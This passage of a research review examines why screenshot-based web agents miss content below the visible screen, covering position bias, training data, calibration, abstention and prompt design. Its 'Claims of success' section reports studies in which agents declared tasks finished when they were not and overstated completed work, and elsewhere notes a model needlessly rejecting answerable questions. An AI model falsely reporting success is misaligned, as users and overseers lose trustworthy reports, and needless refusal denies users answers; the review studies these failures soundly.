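**A preference for plausible visible options** fits the wrong clicks well, but this explanation partly just redescribes them. *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. The researchers saved copies of real pages from Amazon, eBay, Booking, Expedia and NPR, then moved the first item on each page, such as a laptop or a hotel, to the middle or end of the list without changing its content. The agents could scroll up and down before clicking on an item.

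Moving the item down while keeping everything else the same made agents much less likely to choose it. UI-TARS, one of the four agents, clicked the item in 25.6% of trials when it was first and 11.1% when it was last. For GLM-4.1V, the rate fell from 28.0% to 3.0%.

Yu and colleagues also checked whether the agents mentioned the item in their written reasoning, which helps to separate items an agent never considered from items it considered and passed over. For UI-TARS, mentions fell by about half, from 55.6% to 28.6%, roughly in line with its clicks. It may often have chosen before reaching the item. GLM-4.1V still mentioned the item in 32.7% of trials, down from 41.4%, but hardly ever chose it, so reaching the item was not its main obstacle.

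Shops and booking sites usually put the most relevant results first, so an agent could also have a good reason to favour the top of a list. But *Machine-Readable Ads* (2025) likewise found that agents stopped at the first partly relevant offer, even when a better one was one screen further down.

An experiment that varies the visible options is still missing. Researchers could show an agent the same screen with and without a tempting wrong answer, keeping the right answer off-screen both times. If agents swiped more often when the wrong answer was gone, that would show that the visible option itself keeps them from looking further.

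Training data is a plausible cause because much of it consists of questions whose answers are in the image. Models learn to locate elements from "grounding" examples, each pairing a screenshot with a description of an element and the correct place to click. For MolmoWeb, Gupta and colleagues generated more than 7 million of these by listing the clickable elements on a page and describing each one. A model trained this way gets almost no practice at concluding that an element isn't in the screenshot.

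Swipes are also scarce. *SwipeGen* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that grounding datasets leave them out altogether. In five datasets of longer phone tasks, they made up between 2.0% and 21.4% of the actions. *HiconAgent* (2025) reports 12.1% for AndroidControl and 9.4% for GUI-Odyssey, two widely used test sets. People do click more than they swipe, so these proportions aren't necessarily wrong. But a model that has learned to favor clicks will do badly on a test like that of Hu and colleagues, where 88% of the cases needed a swipe.

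Training on more scrolling helps, at least when the model is told to scroll. Xie, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *T2T Technical Report*, turned tutorial videos into about 350,000 training examples for Qwen3-VL-8B. They tested the model on AndroidControl, with a written instruction for each step. Training raised its accuracy on scroll steps from 19.1% to 64.6%, while its accuracy on clicks, 89.5% before training, barely changed.

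The researchers kept the image encoder frozen throughout, so the original model's trouble with scrolling can't have come only from what the encoder could detect. Some of the gain may come from the model answering in the right form, since a scroll counted as correct only if the model also gave the right direction.

Teaching a model to decide to scroll seems harder than teaching it to scroll when told. On AgentNetBench, a desktop test without step-by-step instructions, the same training raised the model's score on scroll actions from 4.6% to only 11.3%. That test includes 18 scrolls and uses different software and scoring, so the comparison is weak evidence at best. It is consistent with the phone app results, where agents that chose to swipe mostly swiped correctly.

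Xie and colleagues also report results on 54 items of OSWorld-G, a grounding test, in which the described element is missing from the screenshot and the model should decline to point. The original model declined 3 times and the trained one never did, although its accuracy on the other 510 items rose from 62.4% to 68.0%. The researchers link this to their decision to leave examples with missing targets out of the training, but a drop from three to zero is too small to prove it. Even before this training, the model failed to report that the element was missing in 51 of the 54 cases.

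One test would be to train two copies of the same model, only one of them with missing-target examples, and see which scrolls more readily. Xie and colleagues kept such examples in their dataset, so this test is possible. The form of the examples would matter. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) describes training cases in which key evidence is deliberately missing and the correct response is always to press a system button. Such cases could teach an agent to stop guessing without teaching it to look further down the page.

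The demonstrations also may not show the reason for scrolling. Much of MolmoWeb's training data came from agents that read the accessibility tree, but MolmoWeb learned from screenshots of the same sessions. In one part of the data, a program found a link in the tree, scrolled until it was in view and clicked it. The program scrolled because of information missing from the screenshot. A model can learn from such examples that scrolling sometimes comes before a click, but it may not learn which visual features should prompt scrolling. This is conjecture, as Gupta and colleagues did not test it.

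The explanation with the least evidence is that agents **avoid extra steps**. Each scroll takes time and counts toward the agent's action limit, and training may favour short routes. Gupta and colleagues write that MolmoWeb's demonstrations are meant to use few actions. They also trained one model on 2,700 human demonstrations and another on 2,700 demonstrations of the same tasks by a text-reading agent. The model trained on the agent's demonstrations completed 53.0% of the WebVoyager tasks, compared with 35.4% for the one trained on human demonstrations. The researchers suspect that people explored more, which made their sessions longer and harder to imitate. If so, developers who choose training data by benchmark score will tend to discard the sessions with more exploration.

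But none of these studies varied how scarce steps were to see whether agents then scrolled more or less. In the live phone test, the harness showed each agent how many actions it had used and how many it was allowed, but the limit for each task stayed the same throughout. MolmoWeb also sometimes gets stuck and scrolls repeatedly without result, which is hard to reconcile with a general reluctance to use steps. A simple experiment would give the same agent the same tasks with limits of 10, 30 and 100 actions, and count how often it scrolls before it answers.

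## Why are the wrong answers confident?

An agent that stops at the top of the returns page can still give a true answer, such as "The part of the page I have read mentions no exception for sale items." It makes a mistake when it drops the qualification and says there is no exception. Whether that conclusion is reasonable depends on how likely the agent was to see an exception if the page had one.

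### When not seeing a rule is evidence against it

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes this exact. Suppose that 60% of shop pages state a certain rule about sale items, and that a page with the rule shows it in the first viewport 25% of the time. (Both numbers are invented for the example.) An agent reads the first viewport correctly and finds no such rule. The chance that the page has none is

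P(no rule | not seen) = P(not seen | no rule) × P(no rule) / P(not seen)

= (1 × 0.40) / (1 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.60) = 0.40 / 0.85 ≈ 47%.

In a hypothetical set of 100 pages, 40 have no rule, 15 show one on the first screen, and 45 show one only further down. The agent finds no rule on 85 first screens, and 40 of those 85 pages, about 47%, really have none. Before looking, the agent should have put the chance of no rule at 40%, so a first screen without a rule is only weak evidence that the page has none.

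Now suppose the agent assumes that a page with the rule would show it in the first viewport 98% of the time. The sum becomes

(1 × 0.40) / (1 × 0.40 + 0.02 × 0.60) = 0.40 / 0.412 ≈ 97%.

With the same formula, screenshot and 60% as before, changing only the assumption about coverage raises the agent's confidence that there is no rule from about 50% to 97%. On the 85 pages where it sees no rule, the agent would be wrong 53% of the time.

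In general, if p is the share of pages with the rule and c is the chance of having seen it if it exists, the answer is (1 − p) / (1 − pc). With p at 60%:

| Chance of having seen the rule if it exists (c) | Chance that the page has no rule, after not seeing it |
|---|---|
| 0% | 40% |
| 25% | 47% |
| 50% | 57% |
| 75% | 73% |
| 90% | 87% |
| 98% | 97% |

Most of the certainty comes from the last part of the search. The value c is not the share of the page's height that the agent has read. If shops tend to put exceptions near the bottom, an agent could read three quarters of the page and still have a c well below 75%.

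A language model doesn't necessarily do this calculation, but it shows where a confident error can come from. Every step after the 98% is sound, so an agent asked to reason more carefully can check each step, find no mistake and arrive at 97% again. To do better, it has to question the 98% or scroll until that figure is accurate. A completeness signal such as "5.0 pages below" helps because it is direct evidence about c.

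An agent's prior belief can also make it confident in a wrong answer, even if c is right. An agent that believes only 5% of shops have such a rule will be 95% sure that there is none before it reads anything, and 96% sure after one screen. Researchers could separate the two causes by telling an agent how little of the page it has seen. If its confidence fell sharply, the cause was its assumption about coverage.

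No published experiment appears to have measured how confident vision agents are about web pages they have only partly seen. The phone test by Hu and colleagues comes closest, but it didn't require an answer or a confidence level. The available evidence comes from photographs, single screenshots and browser tasks with a checkable result.

### Judging what a view would have shown

To estimate c, a model has to work out what its view would and wouldn't contain. *OneScene-Bench* (Suhas, Das and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 300 pairs of photographs, each pair showing the same scene from different positions. An image generator added an object or visual flaw to one photograph in each pair. In half the pairs, the other photograph showed the same spot without the addition, so the two contradicted each other. In the rest, that spot was hidden or out of frame in the other photograph, so the two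 were consistent. c is close to 100% in the contradictory pairs and zero in the consistent ones.

Twelve models judged whether each pair was consistent and scored between 47.0% and 55.7%, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-5.5 scored 54.3%, although it reached 92.7% on another part of the benchmark, where models had to pick which of two objects was nearer to a third. Two of the models called every pair consistent.

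These scores don't fully explain the errors, because a model that failed to notice the additions would also score 50%. Photographs also require a sense of three-dimensional space, which a scrolling page does not. But the result gives little reason to trust that models distinguish "it would have been in view" from "it might be out of view".

In the same benchmark, GPT-5.5 counted objects correctly 70.0% of the time when both photographs showed the same ones. This fell to 38.5% when each photograph contained at least one object that the other lacked, because the model had to recognise the repeats and add the rest. An agent counting chargers across overlapping screenshots has a similar task, so it may miscount even if it scrolls to the end of the page. Its task is easier, though, because screenshots of a scrolled page line up exactly.

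### Declining to answer

He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, measured abstention on ordinary photographs. They wrote 300 questions, and a viewer can't answer half of them from the photograph because, for example, an object is blocked, too small to make out or partly outside the frame. They tested 11 models on each question in two ways, once with only the photograph and the question, and once with a prompt that first asked, "Based only on the image, can a viewer reliably answer the question?"

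When they received only the question, eight open models abstained on an average of 11.4% of the unanswerable items, and three closed ones on 16.3%. When the prompt asked whether the image was sufficient, the same models recognised 78.0% and 94.9% of these items. The newest models in the test show the same gap, but also its price:

| Model | Abstained when given only the question | Recognised the unanswerable items when asked | Rejected answerable items when asked |
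|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 22.0% | 86.0% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.3% | 96.7% | 14.0% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 22.5% | 96.7% | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11.9% | 89.4% | 9.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.6% | 98.7% | 61.6% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 identified nearly every unanswerable question, but it also rejected most of the answerable ones, so its high score partly reflects a general tendency to reject questions. Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-5.4-mini were much better at distinguishing answerable questions from unanswerable ones. The three closed models are all small, cheap versions, and larger ones may behave differently.

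Counting questions, which lead to many false totals, were especially hard. Without the extra question, every untrained model abstained on fewer than 13% of the unanswerable counting items.

He and Chen also recorded the internal states of two Qwen models just before each answer. They averaged the states for answerable and unanswerable questions separately, drew a line through the two averages, and checked where the states for new questions fell along it. A line computed under the yes-or-no prompt also distinguished the two kinds of question when the model was simply answering. It correctly ranked a random pair of one answerable and one unanswerable question about 90% of the time for the smaller model and 94% for the larger. So the models had information about what was missing from the photograph, but it rarely affected what they wrote. He and Chen suspect this is because training mostly rewards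 giving an answer.

They then trained both models to commit to "answerable" or "unanswerable" before writing anything else. On the test set, the smaller model correctly chose whether to answer 86.3% of the time, up from 56.7%. But on two other collections of unanswerable questions, its score rose only from 53.3% to 56.8% and from 50.6% to 55.4%. The model seems to have learned mainly about the type of photograph and question in the test set.

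These results may not carry over to the returns page, because only about 11% of the unanswerable questions in the full collection involve something cropped or out of frame. In more than half, the relevant part of the picture is too small or lacks detail, which the model can in principle detect from the image. The top of the returns page is sharp and looks complete, so even a model that is very good at noticing insufficient evidence in photographs could find no sign that anything is missing.

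Models do similarly on screenshots when the missing thing is a button. Like Qwen3-VL-8B, other models rarely decline the impossible instructions in OSWorld-G. *MEGA-GUI* (2025) lists refusal rates of 38.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 18.5% for Seed1.5-VL and zero for several others. When the researchers added a separate step that only judged whether the instruction was possible, one version refused 68.5% of the impossible instructions and wrongly refused 3.3% of the 510 possible ones. As with the photographs, models did better when judging feasibility was a separate task.

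Training models to refuse when the target is missing has had limited success. *Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis* (2025), which introduced OSWorld-G, describes a model that rarely refused even though its training data included more than 2.6 million examples of impossible instructions. These examples paired instructions with unrelated screenshots, which may have made them too easy, since a spreadsheet command obviously doesn't belong in a photo editor.

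### Stated confidence and accuracy

A model that does answer can still include a confidence level with its answer. The model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be right.

Models tend to state more confidence than their accuracy justifies. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) cites a 2024 study of language models in which most stated confidence fell between 80 and 100. It also describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers gave GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus images degraded by noise, blur or compression at five levels of severity. The models were overconfident at every level, and their calibration worsened as the severity increased. Those models are now old, but the result is still suggestive because they were overconfident even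 when the images were visibly degraded, and a viewport screenshot doesn't give a model that reason for doubt.

Asking the model to think again may not help. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, compared models' stated confidence with and without access to their own reasoning. If confidence came from the reasoning, removing the reasoning should change the confidence substantially. They found that confidence was largely independent of the reasoning in the models they tested, and that training meant to improve calibration could weaken the link further. A model could write that it should recheck, reach a wrong answer and still report high confidence.

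In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, confidence hardly follows from the reasoning at all, unlike in the Bayes example, where it follows correctly from a bad assumption. In either case, a long and careful explanation above "There is no exception for sale items" gives a user little extra reason to believe that answer.

*VL-Calibration* (2026) tries to make stated confidence more informative by training models to report their confidence in what they saw separately from their confidence in their reasoning. This would not be enough on the returns page, where the agent could rightly be sure of both. The agent would also need to report how likely it is that its view contained everything relevant.

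Benchmarks can miss this gap too. In *VB*, Tripathi (2026) gave nine models photographs with questions such as "Is the laundry basket visible in this photo?" and asked for a confidence level with each answer. If the basket is just outside the frame, the right answer is a confident no. But a customer wants to know whether the exception exists, not whether it is visible, and an agent could do very well on Tripathi's test and still confuse the two questions.

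In the test, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were about equally accurate, but they differed sharply in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

### Claims of success

Agents also express confidence by declaring a task finished. The published scores from a test by Decodo, a web-data company, don't compare what an agent reported about a task with what it had done. Decodo scored 45 products on how clearly their makers documented ten functions, then tested selected claims in practice (Lagonsin, 2026, *AI agents fail to ace browsing tasks in Decodo test*). The best products scored 18 out of 20, and purchases were the weakest category, with an average of 0.43 out of 2. The headline of TechRadar's September 2026 report, *Research finds AI agents haven't quite mastered real-world browsing tasks*, continues "despite claiming they can", which refers to claims by the companies that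 sell the agents.

Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues made that comparison in *WebPageBench* (2026). They built six imitation websites in Russian, including a marketplace, a hotel search and a rail ticket office. Each site logs the relevant actions. For a hotel search, the log must contain the right city, dates and number of guests. The benchmark marks a task as completed only if the log meets every condition, and separately records whether the agent signalled that it had finished.

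They ran 24 combinations of model and harness on 152 tasks, once each. The last column of this table follows from their counts of tasks that were both declared finished and completed:

| Model and harness | Observation | Declared finished | Completed | Share of "finished" tasks that were incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna, OpenManus | Page elements and screenshot | 100.0% | 59.2% | 41% |
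| GPT-5.6-luna, OpenHands | Page elements as text | 63.8% | 62.5% | 5% |
| Gemini-3.8-flash, OpenHands | Page elements as text | 46.1% | 57.2% | 1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, Browser Use | Page elements and screenshot | 100.0% | 73.7% | 26% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3-VL | Screenshot only | 49.3% | 48.0% | 24% |
| OpenCUA-72B | Screenshot only | 72.4% | 42.1% | 42% |
| Fara-1.5-9B | Screenshot only | 57.2% | 63.8% | 14% |

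False claims of success depend partly on the harness, not just the model. With OpenManus, GPT-5.6-luna declared every task finished, so its declarations gave no information about which tasks had succeeded. With OpenHands, the same model was wrong in only 5% of the cases where it declared a task finished.

Using screenshots alone didn't make false claims of finishing a task clearly more common. Qwen3.8-27B completed far fewer tasks from screenshots alone than with page elements added, but a similar share of its "finished" signals were false. Several screenshot agents also completed tasks without signaling that they had finished. Fara-1.5-9B did this on 22 of the 97 tasks it completed.

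A "finished" signal is a crude measure of confidence. Emelyanov and colleagues counted the signal rather than the wording of the agent's last message, so an agent that stopped and admitted a problem could still count as claiming success. The tasks were also actions, such as filling a basket. The results don't show how many failures came from content the agent hadn't seen.

Errors in research tasks are more like those on the returns page. *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026) tested agents that gather many facts from the web into one structured answer. Some answers looked complete but lacked fields or included unsupported items. Giving the agents more context and steps made them finish more often but didn't consistently make their answers more accurate.

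Coding agents make similar claims. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), 235 of the unfaithful claims (69.3%) overstated what the work had achieved. The largest group, 110 claims, overstated how complete it was. One agent wrote "All changes are in place" after the program had built without errors, although part of the task was unfinished. Like a false total, this claim described the whole but was based on a check of one part.

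In a much smaller experiment, described in a forum post, a developer ran a browser agent 160 times, with 20 runs for each combination of two models and four tasks. After each run, a program checked the page against a success condition that the agent was never given. Both models logged in to a site successfully every time. The other three tasks were to reach a set number of elements, operate controls that change the page, and delete elements until one was left. On those tasks, the agents falsely reported success in 91 of 120 runs. They did not report failure in any of the 160 runs.

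The developer wrote the software, ran the tests and checked the results alone. The agent read text rather than screenshots. Four tasks are too few to support a general rate, and on two of them both models failed almost every time, which could mean that the agent's interpretation of the task didn't match the hidden condition. The results can also vary a lot between sessions. With nearly identical settings, a third model, tested only on the login task, made false claims in 10% to 60% of its runs, depending on the session.

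In a separate test, the developer deleted the site's cookies halfway through the login task and reloaded the page, which brought back the login form. One of the two models, Mistral Small, then reported the failure in 18 of 20 runs. It could evidently report a failure when the page made it obvious.

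## How does the prompt change the outcome?

In the photograph test by He and Chen, models recognised far more of the unanswerable questions when they were first asked whether the image was sufficient. A few words in the prompt can therefore change whether a model detects that evidence is missing. Unlike those models, a web agent can scroll. A better prompt could lead it to read more of the page, or to limit its answer to the part it has read.

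### Three parts of a prompt

The text that a vision agent receives along with its screenshots comes from three places:

- **The task wording** is the user's request. It may presuppose that the answer is in view, as in "What does this page say about returns?"
- **Standing instructions** come from the developer and stay the same for every task. An example is "Scroll before you conclude that something is absent."
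- **Page-state text** comes from the harness, which writes it afresh at each step. The old Browser Use line "5.0 pages below" was of this kind.

The previous section used *c* for the chance that the agent would have seen a rule if the page had one. A standing instruction to scroll can raise *c*, since an agent that reads more of the page is more likely to come across the rule. Page-state text doesn't change *c*, but it can correct the agent's estimate. The task wording determines what the agent has to claim, and it can also lead the agent to overestimate *c*.

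Developers control only the standing instructions and the page-state text. A customer who asks "Can I return these shoes?" doesn't know what is in the agent's viewport and can't be expected to phrase the question around it.

### A different task on the same page

The 2025 study *Machine-Readable Ads* is now dated, but it shows how strongly the task can affect how far an agent looks. The study used a copy of an Austrian newspaper's website, with the only banner for a combined print and digital subscription placed one viewport down. Three models browsed the site through an early version of Browser Use, and none reported the banner. Each settled for an offer that partly fitted, such as a digital-only subscription.

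The researchers then added the instruction "Browse the site for any available discount codes." Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the banner in most runs, while the other two models hardly improved. In a further test, the researchers moved the target to the tenth page of an endless feed and asked for a discount code for one named shop, but no agent reached that page.

| Model | Found the banner at first | Found it after the added instruction | Average scrolls on the endless feed | Most scrolls in one run |
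|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Never | 8 of 10 runs | 2.5 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Never | 1 of 10 runs | 0.7 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | Never | 0 of 10 runs | 0.8 | 2 |

Claude's improvement is too large to be chance, even with ten runs, but its cause is unclear. The added instruction gives the agent a new goal and doesn't mention scrolling. Claude may have scrolled because the subscription offers at the top of the page no longer looked like acceptable answers. If so, an instruction to scroll might have had a different effect.

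The agents also relied mainly on the page's code, so they were not vision agents in this report's sense. In other tests on the same site, they never clicked on banners whose text was only part of the image, but clicked on almost all of them once the researchers added hidden text. How the researchers coded the test banner may have mattered as much as its position. Reaching the banner also didn't guarantee a correct answer, since GPT-4o once mentioned the right banner in its reasoning and then reported a worse offer.

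On the endless feed, some agents replied that their search for the code had failed. This is literally true and better than saying that no code exists, but a user would probably think the agent had searched the site. No run included more than five scrolls in a row, and the agents had steps left when they stopped. A useful answer would have said how far the agent had looked.

The wording of a prompt can matter even when the goal stays the same. If a model isn't enlarging small text, Anthropic's guide to its computer tool recommends asking about a particular region or element instead of the whole screen. That works for a developer who knows where the text is, but the customer on the returns page can't ask about the sale exception without already suspecting that there is one.

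### "Before deciding something isn't available"

Anthropic anticipated false absences in the prompt for its first public demonstration of computer use, in October 2024. It suggests that the model zoom out until the whole page is visible, or else "make sure you scroll down to see everything before deciding something isn't available." PromptHub's *Anthropic* reproduces the prompt from the demonstration's source code, and Nils Durner's blog has the same wording.

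This instruction is sensible, but it may not help on the returns page. It applies when the model is about to decide that something is unavailable, which describes a false absence. An agent that reads the general policy and answers "Every item can be returned" has instead made a false total, which the instruction doesn't mention. A broader version would also cover answers that contain a count, a ranking, or words such as "all", "only" and "cheapest".

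Zooming out to half size would fit the returns page on about three screens instead of six, but the text would be half as tall. The `zoom` action in Anthropic's current tool instead enlarges part of the display, so it can make small print legible but can't reveal anything below the viewport.

The same 2024 prompt has a separate rule for PDF files. If one screenshot suggests that the model will need the entire document, it should download the file and convert it to text instead of paging through screenshots. The rule replaces vision with text extraction when completeness matters, but it depends on the model recognising from one screenshot that it needs the rest.

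Anthropic's current prompting tips for the computer tool have no equivalent of the old prompt's sentence about scrolling. They recommend simple tasks with explicit steps, and a screenshot after each step to check the result. This check can catch a failed scroll, but not an agent that never tries to scroll. The scrolling advice may now be in the computer-use instructions that the API adds to each request, since the guide prints only their opening lines. Newer models may also need the reminder less. Neither the old prompt nor the current guide gives measurements that would test these explanations.

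An instruction to scroll also addresses only one cause of missing content. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) describes dropdown menus that the operating system draws outside the captured viewport. The model appears to be failing at the task when it can't see the menu. Scrolling won't reveal the menu, so Anthropic recommends using the keyboard or a script.

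An agent told to think harder still needs to be told to scroll through the rest of the page. If it sees only the top of the returns page, it can't work out the text of the sale exception by reasoning. In Anthropic's tests of computer use, the maximum amount of thinking gave no better accuracy than the "high" setting with the Claude 4.6 models, though it did give the best score with Opus 4.7.

### Rules for when to check

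A standing instruction can leave a check to the model's judgement ("verify the answer if you are unsure") or state when the check is due. Han (2026), in *WebFovea*, describes a vision agent built on the second approach. It came second in a contest in which agents had to find specific facts on live websites. It worked from screenshots, with Claude Opus 4.6 as its model, but it had two tools that could search the page's text:

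- `find_text` works like a browser's search box. It scrolls the next match into view but returns no text, so the model still has to read the answer from the screenshot.
- `read_text` returns up to 600 characters of text from near a label that the model names. The agent may use it only to verify a value that it has already read.

The prompt stated when to use `read_text`: "if your answer is a specific value, call read_text once before finished". Han didn't let the model decide when to check because it is "often confident even when it is wrong".

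This reasoning applies to partly visible pages. An agent that mistakes the first screen of the returns page for the whole page has no doubt to make it check. A rule based on the form of the answer can still prompt a check, because the model only has to recognize what kind of claim it is about to make. Han's rule wouldn't cover "Every item can be returned", which contains no specific value, but a rule for claims about what is absent, or about everything on a page, would cover it.

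On six tasks that Han selected to test the tools, rewriting the advice about `find_text` as a rule increased the number of tasks in which the agent used it only from two to three. The agent used `read_text`, which had a rule from the start, in five of the six tasks, but this fixed none of them. It had searched for short, ambiguous labels, one of which matched 124 elements on the page, so the check required by the rule couldn't reveal the error.

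Something similar could easily happen on the returns page. If the agent looked up the text near "returns", the tool might give it the general policy from the top of the page again. The wrong answer would have passed a check, so the agent would be even less likely to scroll. A search for "sale" or "except" would be much more useful, but the agent is unlikely to choose those words unless it is already looking for an exception.

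For this kind of claim, a good rule has to specify what the agent must check, for example "read to the end of the policy" instead of "verify your answer."

The prompt also told the agent to finish only when the answer was visible in the current screenshot. That is a good rule for the contest, where most answers were values, but one screenshot can never show that something is absent. To justify "There is no exception for sale items", an agent would have to read the whole policy, and the last screenshot would show only the end of it.

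Han's work also shows that a prompt can describe actions that the harness doesn't perform. The prompt in the contest's starting code included an instruction to end text with a line break to submit a form, but the program never pressed Enter. This affected 79 of 356 typing actions. An instruction to scroll would also have no effect in a harness like Google's unmodified sample, which ignores scroll requests without reporting an error.

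### Telling the agent about the current page

Page-state text seems the most promising of the three parts because it can give the agent the fact it lacks, though the agent may still not use it.

In Han's test, when an action had no effect, the harness added a note saying that it had detected no change on the page. On ten tasks in which the agent had been repeating itself, it still completed none with the notes and used the same 400 steps in total. The agent acknowledged the notes in its written reasoning but repeated the action anyway.

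The experiment tested one model on ten tasks, chosen because the agent got stuck on them. A note about a failed click also differs from a note about how much of the page is out of view. Still, the experiment shows that an agent can receive and understand accurate information and not act on it. Han concluded that the harness must enforce limits on repeated actions, since instructions in the prompt did not stop them.

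The note may also have failed because it offered no alternative. The old Browser Use text gave the remaining distance and then advised scrolling. A test could compare the distance alone, the advice alone, and both together. In their study of phone apps, Hu and colleagues drew marks on the screenshot and added a sentence to accompany them, but they never tested the sentence without the marks, so the same question remains open there.

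*SkillShift-Bench* describes page-state notes that address partial views more directly. They are based on the scroll check described earlier and distinguish "not currently visible" from "not available".

At each step, a model proposes two actions. The harness then checks whether each action's target exists, is visible, is inside the viewport and is free of overlays. A formula turns the results into a score for each action, and the model compares the two actions in another call and chooses one. An action that requires scrolling gets a lower score but can still be chosen.

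The researchers tested the parts of this method with GPT-5 mini on Magento, a program for running online shops. They averaged the results over six versions of the site, some of which had an altered appearance or a pop-up blocking the page.

| How the agent chose its action | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| It took the model's first proposal | 32.7% |
| The model compared two proposals without page evidence | 37.0% |
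| The model compared two proposals with page evidence | 39.2% |
| The formula chose, using page evidence alone | 27.9% |

Page evidence added about 2 percentage points when the model could weigh it against the task, and the gain appeared in five of the six versions. But when the formula alone determined the choice, the agent did worse than with no evidence. The researchers attribute this to the formula's inability to account for the task's context. Since the formula gives lower scores to targets that need scrolling, it may also have favoured whatever was already in view.

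The visibility notes were only one part of this evidence, and the researchers did not test them separately. The 2 points are therefore an estimate of how much the whole set of checks helped on shop software, and the notes could account for anywhere from none to all of that gain. The tasks also measured whether the agent completed its work, not whether it made false claims about a page.

The order of text and image may also matter. Anthropic recommends putting the instruction before the screenshot, because the model then clicks more accurately. If the same holds for reading, a line stating how much of the page is visible should come before the image. A test could easily compare the two orders.

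### Four prompts for the returns page

The four prompts below share a question and a screenshot of the top of the returns page. The last two each add one thing to the neutral prompt, so any change in the answers can be traced to that addition.

| Prompt | Wording |
|---|---|
| Implied whole | "Here is the shop's returns page. Which items can I return?" |
| Neutral | "Here is a screenshot from the shop's returns page. Which items can I return?" |
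| Scroll rule | The neutral prompt, plus: "Before you say that something is missing or make a claim about all items, scroll to the end of the page. If you can't, say how far you read." |
| Stated share | The neutral prompt, plus: "The screenshot shows the top 900 of 5,400 pixels, which is one sixth of the page." |

What follows are predictions, not results.

If the prompt implies that the agent sees the whole page, the agent has in effect been told that *c* is 100%. We should expect it to often answer "Every item can be returned" without scrolling, and the person who wrote the prompt would be partly to blame.

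The neutral prompt removes that suggestion without adding another. If agents make the error mainly because users describe a screenshot as "the page", the error rate should fall with this prompt. If agents assume that a screenshot is complete whatever the user calls it, the two prompts should give about the same results. The second outcome seems more likely, because the word "screenshot" adds no information to the image.

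With the scroll rule, the agent should scroll more often, reach the exception after three full screens and give the correct answer. But the agent can't learn from the rule that this particular page continues, so it could still ignore the rule if it sees no reason to scroll. The second sentence matters when scrolling fails or the harness doesn't allow it.

Stating how much of the page is visible should change what the agent believes about its view. The agent isn't told to scroll, so it can respond well either by scrolling to the rest of the page or by answering that the visible part allows returns but most of the page is unread. If it does neither, missing information was not the main problem, and the result would resemble what happened with Han's notes.

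These responses would separate further if the prompt stated what share of the page is visible and the harness had no scroll action. Every careful agent would have to qualify its answer, so the test would measure honesty about how much of the page the agent saw, independently of its ability to scroll.

Each prompt also needs a control page that ends at 900 pixels and contains no exception to the returns policy. For this page, the prompt's statement of how much is visible would read "The screenshot shows the whole page", and the agent should answer "Every item can be returned" without hedging. Without this control, a prompt that made the agent hedge about everything would look like a success. Tests across different models and harnesses need further controls, because the same sentence can affect each one differently.

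A product would probably combine the scroll rule with the stated share. The rule makes the agent scroll, and the share shows when scrolling is needed and when it is finished. A test should still include each one separately, because testing only the combination won't show whether either could be left out.

### What caution costs

Reading to the end of the returns page takes five scrolls beyond the first screenshot. Three are enough to find the sale exception, but the agent has to read the rest of the page to rule out others.

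An agent that keeps its history resends every earlier screenshot at each step, so its token use grows faster than the number of screenshots. Anthropic estimates that a screenshot takes roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens, the units of text or image data by which developers pay. If the agent takes five more screenshots before answering, the model receives 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 21 images over six requests, or between 21,000 and 38,000 tokens, compared with one image if the agent answers immediately. Caching, which stores the repeated part of the input, makes the repeats cheaper.

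Han's agent used about 10,600 input tokens per step, mostly because it sent the last five screenshots each time. At that rate, five extra steps would use about 53,000 input tokens.

Grouping actions can greatly reduce the number of images the model receives. Claude can request several actions in one turn, so it could ask for five scrolls with a screenshot after each. The model would then receive one image in the first request and six in the second, for a total of seven instead of the 21 it would receive with one scroll per turn. Without the screenshots between scrolls, the agent would miss most of the page. But grouping also commits the agent to all five scrolls before it knows whether the first has worked.

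More scrolling also uses more of the agent's limited steps. On eight of Han's tasks, the agent solved at most one with a limit of 40 steps and four with a limit of 80, and two of those four needed more than 40 steps. Telling an agent to read further without raising its limit may only replace wrong answers with unfinished tasks.

"Scroll to the end" is a bad instruction for endless feeds and for very long pages, such as the earlier list of 340 chargers, which would fill about 57 screens. To limit scrolling, the contest's starting code ended a task after ten scrolls in a row, but this cut off an agent that was properly reading a long table. Han changed the rule to apply only if the page had also stopped changing, which recovered two tasks. An endless feed keeps changing, however, so only the overall limits of 80 steps and 30 minutes would stop the agent there.

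Sorting by price is a much better way to find the cheapest charger than scrolling through the list. The prompt should therefore specify the evidence the answer needs rather than a particular action. "Check every item that your claim covers, or sort or filter the list so that you don't have to" would let the agent finish in two or three steps. If the site can't sort the list, the prompt can set a limit, such as ten screens, and require the agent to report where it stopped.

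Finally, the prompt can make a model hedge needlessly. In the photograph test by He and Chen, when the prompt asked whether the image was sufficient, Claude Haiku 4.5 also rejected most of the answerable questions, while Qwen3.8-27B rejected few of them. Suppose a shop's agent gets 100 questions, and the visible part of the page is enough to answer 90 of them. At the rates in that test, Claude Haiku would hold back correctly on about 10 questions and needlessly on about 55, compared with about 9 and 6 for Qwen.

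The rates come from photographs and small models, so they won't carry over exactly, but they show why it is useful to tell the agent what share of the page is in view. A general warning that screenshots may be incomplete applies equally to all 100 questions, so the agent has to guess which ones it matters for. A measurement lets the agent answer without a qualification when the whole page is in view. If every answer carried one, customers would have no reason to read it.

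## Would a screenshot of the whole page solve the problem?

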